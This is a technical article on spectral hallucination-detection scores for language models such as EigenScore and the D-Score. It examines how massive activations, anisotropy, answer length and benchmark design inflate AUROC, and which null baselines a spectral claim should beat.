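### One very long token

Massive activations affect scores computed over the tokens of one text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves that one token with a very long hidden state is enough to create a dominant eigenvalue. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the total squared length of all the others, and A the average squared cosine between the first and the others, weighted by the others' squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is at least M + AR, because M + AR is the sum of the hidden states' squared components along the first one's direction, and the sum along any direction is at most the largest eigenvalue.

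Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular, and the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The largest eigenvalue then makes up 99.99% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Effective rank is about 2, compared with 100 if all the hidden states were equally long. The D-Score falls to 1 for any tolerance τ below 1,000.

The effect on the Hidden Score is smaller and shrinks as the text gets longer. The long token adds ln(1,000²) to the sum of the log eigenvalues, which the score divides by the number of tokens. This raises the score by 0.69 for a text of 20 tokens, 0.14 for 100 tokens and 0.03 for 400.

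Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in LLaMA3 8B. They removed the first layer's feedforward update to the first token, which kept the length of that token's hidden state within twice that of the other tokens. The entropy of the eigenvalue shares then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

The first token's hidden state contains little information about the rest of the text, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the first token's massive activation to one layer, after which its hidden state is nearly the same for every input. Leaving the first token out of the matrix is therefore a correction that loses little information, although some models have massive activations on other tokens too. The choice of layer also matters, because in the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied,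 the first token's hidden state was typically more than 1,000 times as long as the others in the middle layers, but less than 10 times as long near the last layer.

EigenScore avoids this problem because it uses only the last token of each answer, but a direction that all last tokens share can still distort it.

### What do the remedies remove?

Chen and colleagues centre each vector by subtracting the mean of its own coordinates. This leaves a shared direction in place unless that direction has the same value in every coordinate. Another form of centring subtracts the average of the ten answers' vectors, which removes the shared direction along with everything else the answers have in common, such as the topic of the question. Losing that information matters little for a measure of disagreement, as long as the score still reflects the size of what remains.

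Another option is to subtract the average hidden state over many unrelated prompts and scale each vector back to length 1. If every text has the same component along the shared direction, this recovers the original geometry exactly. Ten unrelated answers return to an effective rank of 10, and an even split between two answers returns to 2. This method requires a reference set from the same model, layer and token position, and it will not be enough for a model like Qwen3-8B, where two strong directions remain after centring.

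Removing the leading directions deals with these artifacts, but the result depends on where the directions come from. If a detector computes them from the ten centred answers it is scoring, and those are evenly split between two distinct answers, the hidden states differ along only one direction. Removing that direction erases the difference between the two answers. Taking the directions from a separate reference set is safer, though removing them may still discard useful information.

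The directions with the most variance can lack the information of interest. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a hidden state came from. At the layers with the strongest apparent sharing between languages, classifiers that used the directions holding 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while classifiers that used the remaining 2% were right 96% to 99% of the time. A score based mainly on the high-variance directions would miss this information. It might also miss differences in meaning between answers, but the experiment did not test that.

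Whitening goes further and rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. Godey and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce anisotropy in sentence vectors and improve results on later tasks. But whitening with the covariance of the ten answers themselves would make an eigenvalue score useless, because all the nonzero eigenvalues would be equal. The score would then depend only on how many there were, which usually reflects only the number of distinct strings.

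Whitening with a reference set keeps more, but it magnifies weak directions, including those that look weak only by chance. Even with ten reference vectors for every dimension, sampling noise would cause whitening to turn equal true variances into variances ranging from 0.58 to 2.1.

To make the model less overconfident, Chen and colleagues clip extreme activations in its second-to-last layer. They store the activations of 3,000 recent tokens and, for each coordinate, limit values to the cutoffs for the highest and lowest 0.2%. The table gives the AUROC before and after clipping for EigenScore and lexical similarity.

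| Model and questions | EigenScore | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 0.793 → 0.804 | 0.748 → 0.766 |
| LLaMA-7B, NQ | 0.759 → 0.765 | 0.738 → 0.748 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 0.753 → 0.765 | 0.712 → 0.726 |
| OPT-6.7B, NQ | 0.771 → 0.779 | 0.715 → 0.724 |

EigenScore gained about one point, and lexical similarity gained slightly more in every case. Since lexical similarity uses no hidden states, clipping must have changed the models' answers. This probably explains EigenScore's gain too, because EigenScore is computed from a middle layer, and clipping a later layer can change the middle layer only by changing the text. This kind of clipping also wouldn't remove an outlier dimension, because a coordinate that is large for every token usually stays within limits based on its own values.

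### Are the dominant directions worth keeping?

Anisotropy doesn't appear to harm the models themselves. Holmström and colleagues trained models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families did best, and both were among the most anisotropic. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that simple classifiers work best on hidden states from the middle layers, where the token matrix is most compressed. Some anisotropy is also expected on theoretical grounds. Timothee Mickus and colleagues argued in 2024 that a perfectly isotropic space is incompatible with clusters, which a detector looks for as a sign that a model is uncertain between a few answers.

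Attempts to make models more isotropic have mostly failed to improve them. Ding and colleagues tried three calibration methods on language understanding, translation and summarisation, and found no consistent benefit. The most aggressive method, spectrum control, makes the singular values of the model's output matrix decay more slowly. In a translation model, it raised one measure of isotropy from 0.88 to its maximum of 1.00. But BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English.

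These results give reason not to change the model, but less reason to avoid correcting a measurement. Spectrum control alters what the model computes, whereas a detector can centre a copy of the hidden states without changing the model. A direction can be essential to the model even if it doesn't help a detector judge whether ten answers agree.

Anisotropy may also matter less among answers to a single question. Xingyu Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 that hidden states form separate clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and are roughly isotropic within them. Answers to one prompt may well lie close together in such a region, and subtracting their average would then remove most of the global cone. But differences in wording would remain and could still raise the effective rank.

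## How much of a detector's success comes from answer length and benchmark design?

Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, and each new wording adds another eigenvalue above EigenScore's floor. If each word of a sampled answer has an independent 95% chance of matching the most common version, a three-word answer matches in full 86% of the time, a 12-word answer 54% and a 30-word answer 21%. Two models could therefore have the same uncertainty about the facts but get very different scores because one replies with a date and the other with a sentence. If wrong answers also tend to be longer, EigenScore can predict errors without measuring uncertainty about meaning.

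### Counting words instead

Denis Janiak and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Illusion of Progress*. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and questions from NQ-Open (3,610), TriviaQA (3,842) and SQuAD (4,150). For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1.0 and computed the uncertainty scores from them. They then sampled one more answer at 0.1 and tested how well the scores predicted whether it was correct. They ran the experiment both with the question alone (zero-shot) and with five worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

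EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, so a linear relationship with length accounts for 68% and 80% of its variance. Effective rank, computed from eigenvalues rather than singular values, had correlations with length of 0.763 and 0.803. Semantic entropy was less correlated with length, at 0.436 and 0.631.

They then used length itself as a detector. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets.

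| Score | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.611 | 0.697 |
| Average length of the ten answers | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.530 | 0.610 |
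| Length of the judged answer | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.693 |

Average length came within 0.03 AUROC of EigenScore on Llama and beat it on Mistral in the few-shot setting. The two scores are correlated highly enough that they probably flag many of the same answers, though similar AUROCs alone wouldn't show this. Semantic entropy beat the best length measure in every column, by 0.02 to 0.08.

Some of the length signal may come from refusals, which Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations. With few-shot prompts, Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. Refusals are usually full sentences, so they tend to be longer than right answers, which are often just a name or a date. Refusals do express uncertainty, but a detector can recognise them from the text without using hidden states.

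### Labels that depend on length

The problem gets worse if the method for labelling answers also penalises length, as ROUGE-L does. If an answer of n words contains the entire m-word reference answer, its precision is m/n and its recall is 1. ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean, 2m/(m + n). Under the threshold of 0.3 that Janiak and colleagues took from earlier work, such an answer counts as wrong if it is more than 5.7 times as long as the reference.

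In one example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". When the reference is one word, any answer longer than five words counts as wrong under ROUGE. The model's 12-word sentence ends with the right year but scores 0.15, so it counts as wrong. Yet "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as right when the reference is "24 episodes". Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge's labels.

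The next table shows how the choice of labels changed the AUROCs on those questions.

| Score | Llama: ROUGE | Llama: judge | Mistral: ROUGE | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the judged answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Under ROUGE, counting the words in one answer worked better than EigenScore for both models. With the judge's labels, length lost the most and semantic entropy the least. (The paper's percentage drops look larger than they are, because they divide by the lower AUROC. EigenScore's 30.4% drop on Mistral is 20 points, or 23% of the original value.)

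The conclusion depends on the judge being better than ROUGE, so three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to compare the two methods. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. These figures fit the reported precision and recall if they are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge would then have matched the human labels on about 87% of the answers, and ROUGE on about 49%. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, because this one deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed. The judge's agreement with the human labels was close to the annotators' agreement with one another, which was 0.799.

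In a further experiment, Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers without changing their content by duplicating sentences, then computed the AUROC again with ROUGE labels. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four. The detector was probably perplexity, because its AUROCs elsewhere in the paper match the starting values on two of the three question sets.

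Repeating answers could make a detector that responds to length appear to improve, because ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. At a threshold of 0.3, an answer that contains the reference and is written twice passes only if its original length was at most 2.8 times that of the reference. If it is written five times, the limit is 1.1 times. With more repetition, the labels depend more on whether the original answer was short. Raising the threshold has a similar effect, since at 0.7 even an unrepeated answer can be at most 1.9 times as long as the reference. This may explain part of the rise in EigenScore's AUROC when Chen and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.3 to 0.7.

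In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) argue that any bias shared by the score and the labels shifts AUROC systematically, whereas independent errors would only add noise. For example, a detector that only distinguishes long answers from short ones has a true AUROC of 0.5 on 100 short and 100 long answers if half of each group is wrong. If the labelling method marks 30 right answers as wrong, and all 30 are long, the measured AUROC rises to 0.665. If the 30 errors are divided evenly between short and long answers, it stays at 0.5. Collecting more data would make the estimate of 0.665 more precise without bringing it closer to the true value.

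Replacing ROUGE with a language model as the judge does not rule out such biases. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could affect both the judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence, and warn that these biases are harder to spot than length bias.

### How length enters the formulas

Dahlem and colleagues describe how a score can depend on length through hidden states, attention and output probabilities. The size and even the direction of the effect differ among the three.

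The number of tokens directly affects the eigenvalues used in hidden-state scores. If hidden states have constant variance v along some direction, the corresponding eigenvalue of their centred Gram matrix is (n − 1)v for n tokens, so its logarithm grows as ln(n − 1). Going from 100 to 400 tokens adds 1.39. Dahlem and colleagues say that LLM-Check's Hidden Score grows this way, but it does so only if later tokens vary along the same directions as earlier ones. When hidden states are noise spread over thousands of dimensions, new tokens mostly add new directions, and the score falls slightly with length. With real text, the score could rise or fall with length, which fits the correlations of −0.185 for Llama and 0.311 for Mistral in *The Illusion of Progress*.

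The D-Score cannot exceed the number of tokens. Raimondi and colleagues also prove that it cannot exceed τ² times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue. For example, if the largest eigenvalue is 40% of the sum and τ is 5, the D-Score is at most 62, however long the text is. Length can therefore affect the score most when no single eigenvalue dominates.

Raimondi and colleagues leave results for texts of similar length to future work. This gap matters more because they label a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one error. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence texts and 65% of ten-sentence texts would be labeled hallucinated. These labels are correct, unlike those ROUGE gets wrong, but a detector can still score better on them by measuring length.

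LLM-Check's attention score uses the weight each token places on itself, and it changes with length even if the pattern of attention stays the same. The i-th token can attend to i tokens, including itself, so if it spreads its attention evenly, its weight on itself is 1/i. The average of these weights over n tokens is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100.

Output probabilities are the least affected by answer length. If the tokens come from the same distribution, the expected average entropy per token does not depend on length, though the average is less noisy in longer texts. The highest token entropy does tend to increase with length. If token entropies followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected maximum would be 2.9 for 10 tokens and 5.2 for 100.

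Dividing a spectral feature by a simple function of length may not remove its dependence on length. In GPT-2, one such feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length. After Dahlem and colleagues divided it by √n, the correlation was −0.61.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Dahlem and colleagues instead control for length when they evaluate the score. Their length-controlled AUROC works as follows.

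1. Sort the answers by their number of tokens, leaving out the prompt, and split them into bins of equal size. Use the fewest bins that give at least 25 right–wrong pairs in every bin and keep the rank correlation between score and length within ±0.10 in each.
2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction from the score.
3. Compute the AUROC of these residuals in each bin.
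4. Average the AUROCs, giving each bin a weight proportional to its number of right–wrong pairs.

Bins in which right and wrong answers are both common get more weight. A bin with 5 wrong answers and 95 right ones has 475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while a bin with 50 of each has 2,500. If their AUROCs are 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted average is 0.65.

Before any control, answer length alone scored 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers were longer on HaluEval (length and error correlated at 0.70) but slightly shorter on the other two (−0.21 and −0.13). A score that rises with length could therefore look good on one benchmark and be misleading on another.

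Controlling for answer length brings the AUROC of length itself down to about 0.5 by construction. It lowered the AUROCs of other scores by as much as 0.28. LLM-Check's hidden-state features lost about 0.09, and output entropy hardly changed. The hidden-state features were best or tied for best in 7 of the 11 model-benchmark combinations where they applied, with length-controlled AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.72 in those 7. This suggests hidden states carry a moderate signal beyond length, although the simplified version of EigenTrack did worse in the same test.

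The evidence is weakest on HaluEval because its right and wrong answers overlap so little in length. Only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. Nearly all the useful comparisons therefore come from answers of intermediate length.

Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to choose the direction of each score, so no reported value can fall below 0.5. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a random score evaluated this way would average about 0.55. The bias is smaller in larger samples.

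The benchmarks supplied the answers in this test, so differences in length reflect how people or other models wrote them. The test can therefore show whether a score contains information beyond length, but not whether a model writes more when it is unsure. Dahlem and colleagues ran LLM-Check only on small, older models, though they extended the test of their own attention features to newer ones, including LLaMA-3.1-8B.

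### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Length is one of several clues a benchmark can contain. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six benchmarks using Llama-3.3-70B, and tested a few of them on 11 other models. In four of the benchmarks, right and wrong answers both appear in the prompt. A detector can then do well by recognising how the benchmark's creators wrote the two kinds of answer.

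DRIFT, a classifier trained on how hidden states change between upper layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with the benchmark's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the language model generated its own. Most of its apparent success therefore depended on the format of the test.

They also built a baseline that compares the vocabulary of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer and uses nothing from inside the model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal benchmark, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector in use would not have the reference answer, so these figures are less informative than they look. Answer length is a cleaner control because measuring it doesn't require a reference answer, and it did almost as well on HaluEval.

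The other two benchmarks, RAGTruth and HaluBench, are supposed to avoid the problem because they contain freely generated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the vocabulary baseline performs at chance on this kind of data, but their results table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench, so HaluBench also contains textual clues. DRIFT scored 0.915 there and SAPLMA, an earlier classifier trained on a single layer, scored 0.911, both well above the baseline.

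EigenScore scored 0.50 on four of the six benchmarks, 0.55 on the legal one and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The comparison seems to have the same mismatch as Aiersilan's, so these low scores may not be decisive. EigenScore depends on new answers from the tested model, while the labels appear to belong to a fixed set of answers that all 12 models share.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in their table, a classifier trained on the variance of each hidden-state coordinate across ten sampled answers reached 0.78 there and 0.82 on HaluBench. This exception is relevant to spectral scores because the classifier, like EigenScore, uses the spread between answers, though it also learns from labels which coordinates matter. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA because the model often repeated common myths with little variation.

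Success on one benchmark did not carry over reliably to others. After training on HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.522 on RAGTruth and 0.519 on MedHallu. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so the pattern it had learned was reversed there.

### Scores that change with the subject

Even a score that needs no training can fail to transfer if its typical value differs between subjects. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues studied this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026). They wrote questions about arithmetic, historical dates and counting words, and put every answer into a sentence of the form "the answer to the question is [number]." They created wrong answers by changing the number, for example from 600 to 607 for 20 × 30.

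This design keeps right and wrong answers almost equal in length, and the model did not choose any of them. Within each subject, the Hidden Score, LLM-Check's attention score and the entropy of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues all still correlated with error. This is evidence that these scores can reflect more than length, but they may reflect an unexpected number rather than uncertainty.

When Yeats and colleagues pooled the subjects, the differences between subjects were larger than the differences between right and wrong answers. Such differences can lower the pooled AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.76 within each of two equally sized subjects, but gives far higher scores to all the answers in one subject than to those in the other. If half the answers in each subject are wrong, half of the right–wrong pairs contain answers from different subjects, and the detector orders those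 pairs no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is then 0.63.

Pooling subjects can also make a useless detector look good. If 80% of answers are wrong in the subject with higher scores and 20% are wrong in the other, a score that carries no information within either subject still has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. The pooled AUROC on a varied benchmark can therefore mostly measure which subjects are difficult.

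Yeats and colleagues correct for the subject by comparing each answer's score with the average score of altered versions of the same answer. For "12", the alternatives might be 13, 9 and 15. Only a right answer should score lower than its altered versions. On the pooled data, this correction raised the AUROC by more than 34 points over the best uncorrected score. It is easy to apply to a number in a fixed sentence, but applying it to free text would require a way to choose which claim to change and find plausible alternatives.

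They also tested two other faults: incomplete answers, which stop before the number, and incoherent answers, which give two contradictory statements in a row. The Hidden Score and attention score were strong detectors of incomplete answers, and the entropy of the eigenvalues was a strong detector of incoherent ones. But an incoherent answer is about twice as long, and the maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens, so the entropy may again reflect length more than contradiction.

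### Is length itself a sign of uncertainty?

A defender of spectral scores could argue that length is part of the signal. A model that does not know an answer may add context, hedge or build on an initial mistake. Janiak and colleagues suggest that elaboration and this "snowball effect" make wrong answers longer. If uncertainty makes answers longer, and longer answers raise EigenScore, comparing only answers of equal length removes part of what the score should measure. If uncertainty affected EigenScore only through length, the length-controlled AUROC would be 0.5 even though the score had detected real uncertainty.

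The few-shot results give this reply some support. The examples in the prompt show the model a short answer format, which should remove some of the variation in length unrelated to uncertainty. With these examples, average length became a better detector for both models, and its score rose from 0.680 to 0.721 for Llama and from 0.645 to 0.713 for Mistral. This is consistent with the remaining variation reflecting uncertainty more closely, though more recognisable refusals could also contribute.

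The standard deviation of answer length is linked even more directly to disagreement, because answers of different lengths must be different strings. For Llama on TriviaQA in the few-shot setting, it scored 0.806, compared with 0.762 for EigenScore. But like a count of distinct wordings, it also rises when answers mean the same thing but are phrased differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

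Length-controlled AUROC is therefore best understood as measuring what a score adds to length, and raw AUROC as measuring the two together. A low controlled value does not prove that the original signal was spurious. But if length explains a detector's success, a researcher can count words instead of computing eigenvalues, and the detector will be unreliable wherever length is. Wrong answers were longer on HaluEval but slightly shorter on MedHallu, and a request for full sentences can lengthen an answer without increasing the model's uncertainty.

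## Which null baselines should a spectral claim beat?

Answer length is only one ordinary explanation for a good AUROC. Sample size, dimension, shared directions and wording also change the eigenvalues. A researcher can test each explanation with a null baseline, which is the distribution of a score when the claimed structure is absent and everything else stays the same. Null baselines differ in how much of the real data's structure they preserve. Isotropic noise preserves very little, so almost any real text beats it. Paraphrases of one answer preserve nearly everything except differences in meaning, but researchers seem to have barely tried them.

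### How to test a score against a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a general test for claims about the inside of neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analyses made very many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some results were significant by chance.

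The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Some of its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes false positives like these. It doesn't help when a result is far above chance for a reason unrelated to what the model has learned. For those cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on B null models and computing

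p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the null is true, the real score is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Adding 1 counts the real score among them, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. If 3 of 99 null scores are at least as large as the real one, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100.

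The null has to include every choice the researcher made. Raimondi and colleagues report the D-Score's AUROC at its best layer. If a model had 32 independent layers, at least one would pass a 5% test by chance 81% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the true rate is lower, but the best layer should still be selected anew for each null draw. Testing many questions separately creates a similar problem. Among 1,000 questions with no real structure, about 50 would pass at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 1,000, and reaching a p-value that small takes at least 19,999 null draws.

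This approach has two well-known forerunners. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount that many methods produced nearly the same maps as before when the network's weights were randomized or it was trained on shuffled labels. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label and measure how well a probe can learn it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels as well as real ones, its accuracy reveals little about the hidden states.

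### Nulls from weakest to strongest

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Number of vectors, dimension, total variance | All preferred directions | Sample size and dimension |
| Coordinates shuffled separately (parallel analysis) | The values of each coordinate | Correlation between coordinates | Coordinates with unusual averages or variances |
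| Gaussian surrogates | Average vector, covariance, correlation between tokens | Clusters and anything specific to the question | Anisotropy and correlated tokens |
| Paraphrases of one answer | Question, model, meaning, variety of wording | Differences in meaning | Wording |
| Labels shuffled among answers of similar length | Scores and lengths | Any link between score and correctness beyond length | Length |
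| Random weights | The text and the model's architecture | Everything the model learned | Surface features of the text |

The order is only rough. The last three nulls test different explanations, so beating one of them does not imply beating the others.

### Isotropic noise

Ettori and colleagues use isotropic noise as their null model and interpret any departure from it as structure. That is correct, but this null is easy to beat. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) applies a similar null to attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. It draws Gaussian keys with the same mean and variance as the real ones. After centring, the null spectrum depends only on the ratio of tokens to dimensions, so it is the same for every model of the same shape. Beating it shows only that the keys vary more in some directions than in others.

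Two nulls that sound stricter are useless for eigenvalue scores because they leave the eigenvalues unchanged. Every null score then equals the real one, so p is always 1. The first null shuffles whole hidden states among the tokens of a text, which only reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* notes a similar problem with graphs, where shuffling the keys among the nodes leaves the matrix of distances unchanged. The second null applies a random rotation to all the hidden states, an option listed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

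### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis is a standard way to decide how many components of a dataset are larger than noise would produce. John Horn proposed it in 1965, and Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu introduced the permutation version in 1992. It can be applied to hidden states.

1. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix and subtract the average row.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately, and repeat this several times to get several null matrices.
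3. Compare the largest singular value of the real matrix with the largest ones of the null matrices. If it exceeds a chosen percentile of them, count one component.
4. Do the same for the second largest, the third largest and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives a default of 19 permutations and requires the real value to exceed all of them, so pure noise has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a first component.

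Shuffling breaks up components that involve many coordinates, because they depend on those coordinates' values lining up in the same rows. Each column keeps its own values, so a coordinate with very large variance is just as prominent in the null matrices and will not be mistaken for structure. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that the method finds the components that are clearly above the noise if each component involves many coordinates, the noise in different coordinates is independent, and the number of dimensions is not small compared with the number of vectors. Hidden states easily meet the last condition, but the proof is for a number of vectors that grows without limit, so it does not cover ten answers.

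The main weakness of parallel analysis is that it assumes independent noise. Suppose differences in wording move the hidden states in only 20 directions. If these are 20 of the model's own coordinates, shuffling keeps the noise in 20 dimensions, but if they are at an angle to the coordinates, shuffling scatters the noise over thousands of dimensions and the null becomes almost isotropic. The real data has the same eigenvalues in both cases, but the null is far easier to beat in the second, so parallel analysis would report ordinary wording noise as a set of real components.

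Parallel analysis can also miss real components. A strong component adds variance to many columns, and shuffling turns that variance into extra noise, which can hide weaker components. Statisticians call this shadowing. Removing each component from the data before testing the next can help, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals. Models such as Qwen3-8B, where two directions hold 98% of the variance after centring, may be especially prone to shadowing.

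### Surrogates with realistic noise

A stronger null also keeps the correlations between coordinates. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013), which discusses brain recordings, explains that such surrogate data preserve some measured statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. If the preserved statistics are the mean and covariance, the most random distribution is a Gaussian.

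To build a surrogate for K sampled answers, a researcher can collect the hidden states of answers to many other prompts, using the same model, layer and token position. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in topic, and the covariance Σ of what remains describes how answers to a single prompt usually vary. The best prompts for this are those whose answers all had the same meaning, because Σ then reflects only wording. Each null draw consists of K random vectors with covariance Σ, centered on the average hidden state of the real answers.

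For the T tokens of one text, the surrogate also needs the correlation between tokens. If R is the T by T matrix of these correlations and G is a T by d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, then

X = R^(1/2) G Σ^(1/2)

has the required correlations in both directions, and adding the average hidden state to every row completes the surrogate. Here Σ should come from the tokens of other texts. This surrogate would reproduce the apparent spikes that correlated tokens create in pure noise, so they would no longer count as evidence of structure.

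Neuroscientists have a method that needs no estimate of R. *Coarse--graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) shifts each neuron's whole time series by a random amount, which preserves its correlation over time but breaks its alignment with other neurons. The paper avoids the usual approach of shuffling each neuron's activity over time because that treats every time point as an independent sample. The coordinates of hidden states could be shifted in the same way, but a 100-token text allows only 100 different shifts. With 4,096 coordinates, about 41 would share each shift and stay aligned. Shifting also has the weakness of parallel analysis, because it removes the ordinary correlations between coordinates.

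Researchers should check that a surrogate matches the data in the ways it is meant to. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* criticizes one study for never directly showing this match for recordings from one brain area. For hidden states, the average cosine, total variance and participation ratio are easy to compare between the surrogate and the data.

The participation ratio is a particularly useful check because a covariance estimated from too few vectors looks too concentrated. If the true participation ratio is 500 and Σ comes from 500 vectors, the surrogate's will be about 250. The surrogate's leading eigenvalue will then tend to be too large, making it harder to show that a real direction stands out. Its overall spread will also be too narrow, so a set of answers can more easily appear unusually varied.

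### Paraphrases of one answer

Dahlem and colleagues point out that paraphrases of a correct answer raise token entropy without making the answer less reliable. Spectral scores have the same problem, and a null made of paraphrases tests for it. A researcher could take the model's most common answer, ask another language model to reword it, and run each version through the original model after the same prompt. Scores for many sets of K paraphrases show how much spread to expect when the meaning stays the same.

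Each null set of paraphrases should match the real answers in length, in the number of distinct strings and in how often each string occurs. Ten different wordings of one answer can have a much higher EigenScore than two unrelated answers given five times each (−1.84 compared with −5.20 in the earlier example), so a null made of ten wordings would make that disagreement look unusually certain. The appropriate null has two wordings of one answer, each given five times. If the two wordings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, this null scores −5.37, slightly below the real disagreement, as it should.

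The model's own samples may be a better source of reworded answers for a null baseline than another model's paraphrases. For the question about when Mass in Latin ended, replacing the only answer that wasn't 1969 with another phrasing of 1969 would show how much of the EigenScore came from wording. Sampling the same prompt more times would provide enough phrasings for a full null distribution.

### Answers of similar length

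A common null for AUROC shuffles the correctness labels among all answers. This breaks the link between answer length and correctness, so a detector that measures only length can beat the null. Shuffling labels only among answers of similar length keeps that link.

Suppose that 20 of 100 short answers and 80 of 100 long answers are wrong. A score that ranks every long answer above every short one, and is otherwise random, has an AUROC of about 0.80. Ordinary shuffling gives AUROCs around 0.50 that exceed 0.57 only about 5% of the time, so the score looks highly significant. Shuffling within each length group gives AUROCs around 0.80, so the score would need an AUROC of about 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level. This test gives a p-value for the raw AUROC, whereas length-controlled AUROC estimates how much signal remains after accounting for length. Shuffling within subjects would test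 whether differences in difficulty between subjects explain the result.

### Models with random weights

A network with random weights still turns different strings into different hidden states, so its EigenScore should rise with the number of distinct wordings. To use it as a null, a researcher would sample answers from the trained model, since a randomized copy would write gibberish, and then compute the answers' hidden states with the randomized copy. If the copy's EigenScore predicted errors about as well as the trained model's, the score would mainly reflect surface features of the text. The published tests of EigenScore covered earlier do not include this comparison.

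Results for probes show why comparing with randomized models is worthwhile. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 randomized copies. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the randomized copies. In identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers may still encode part of speech, since it is often clear from the word itself and some information about the word survives random layers.

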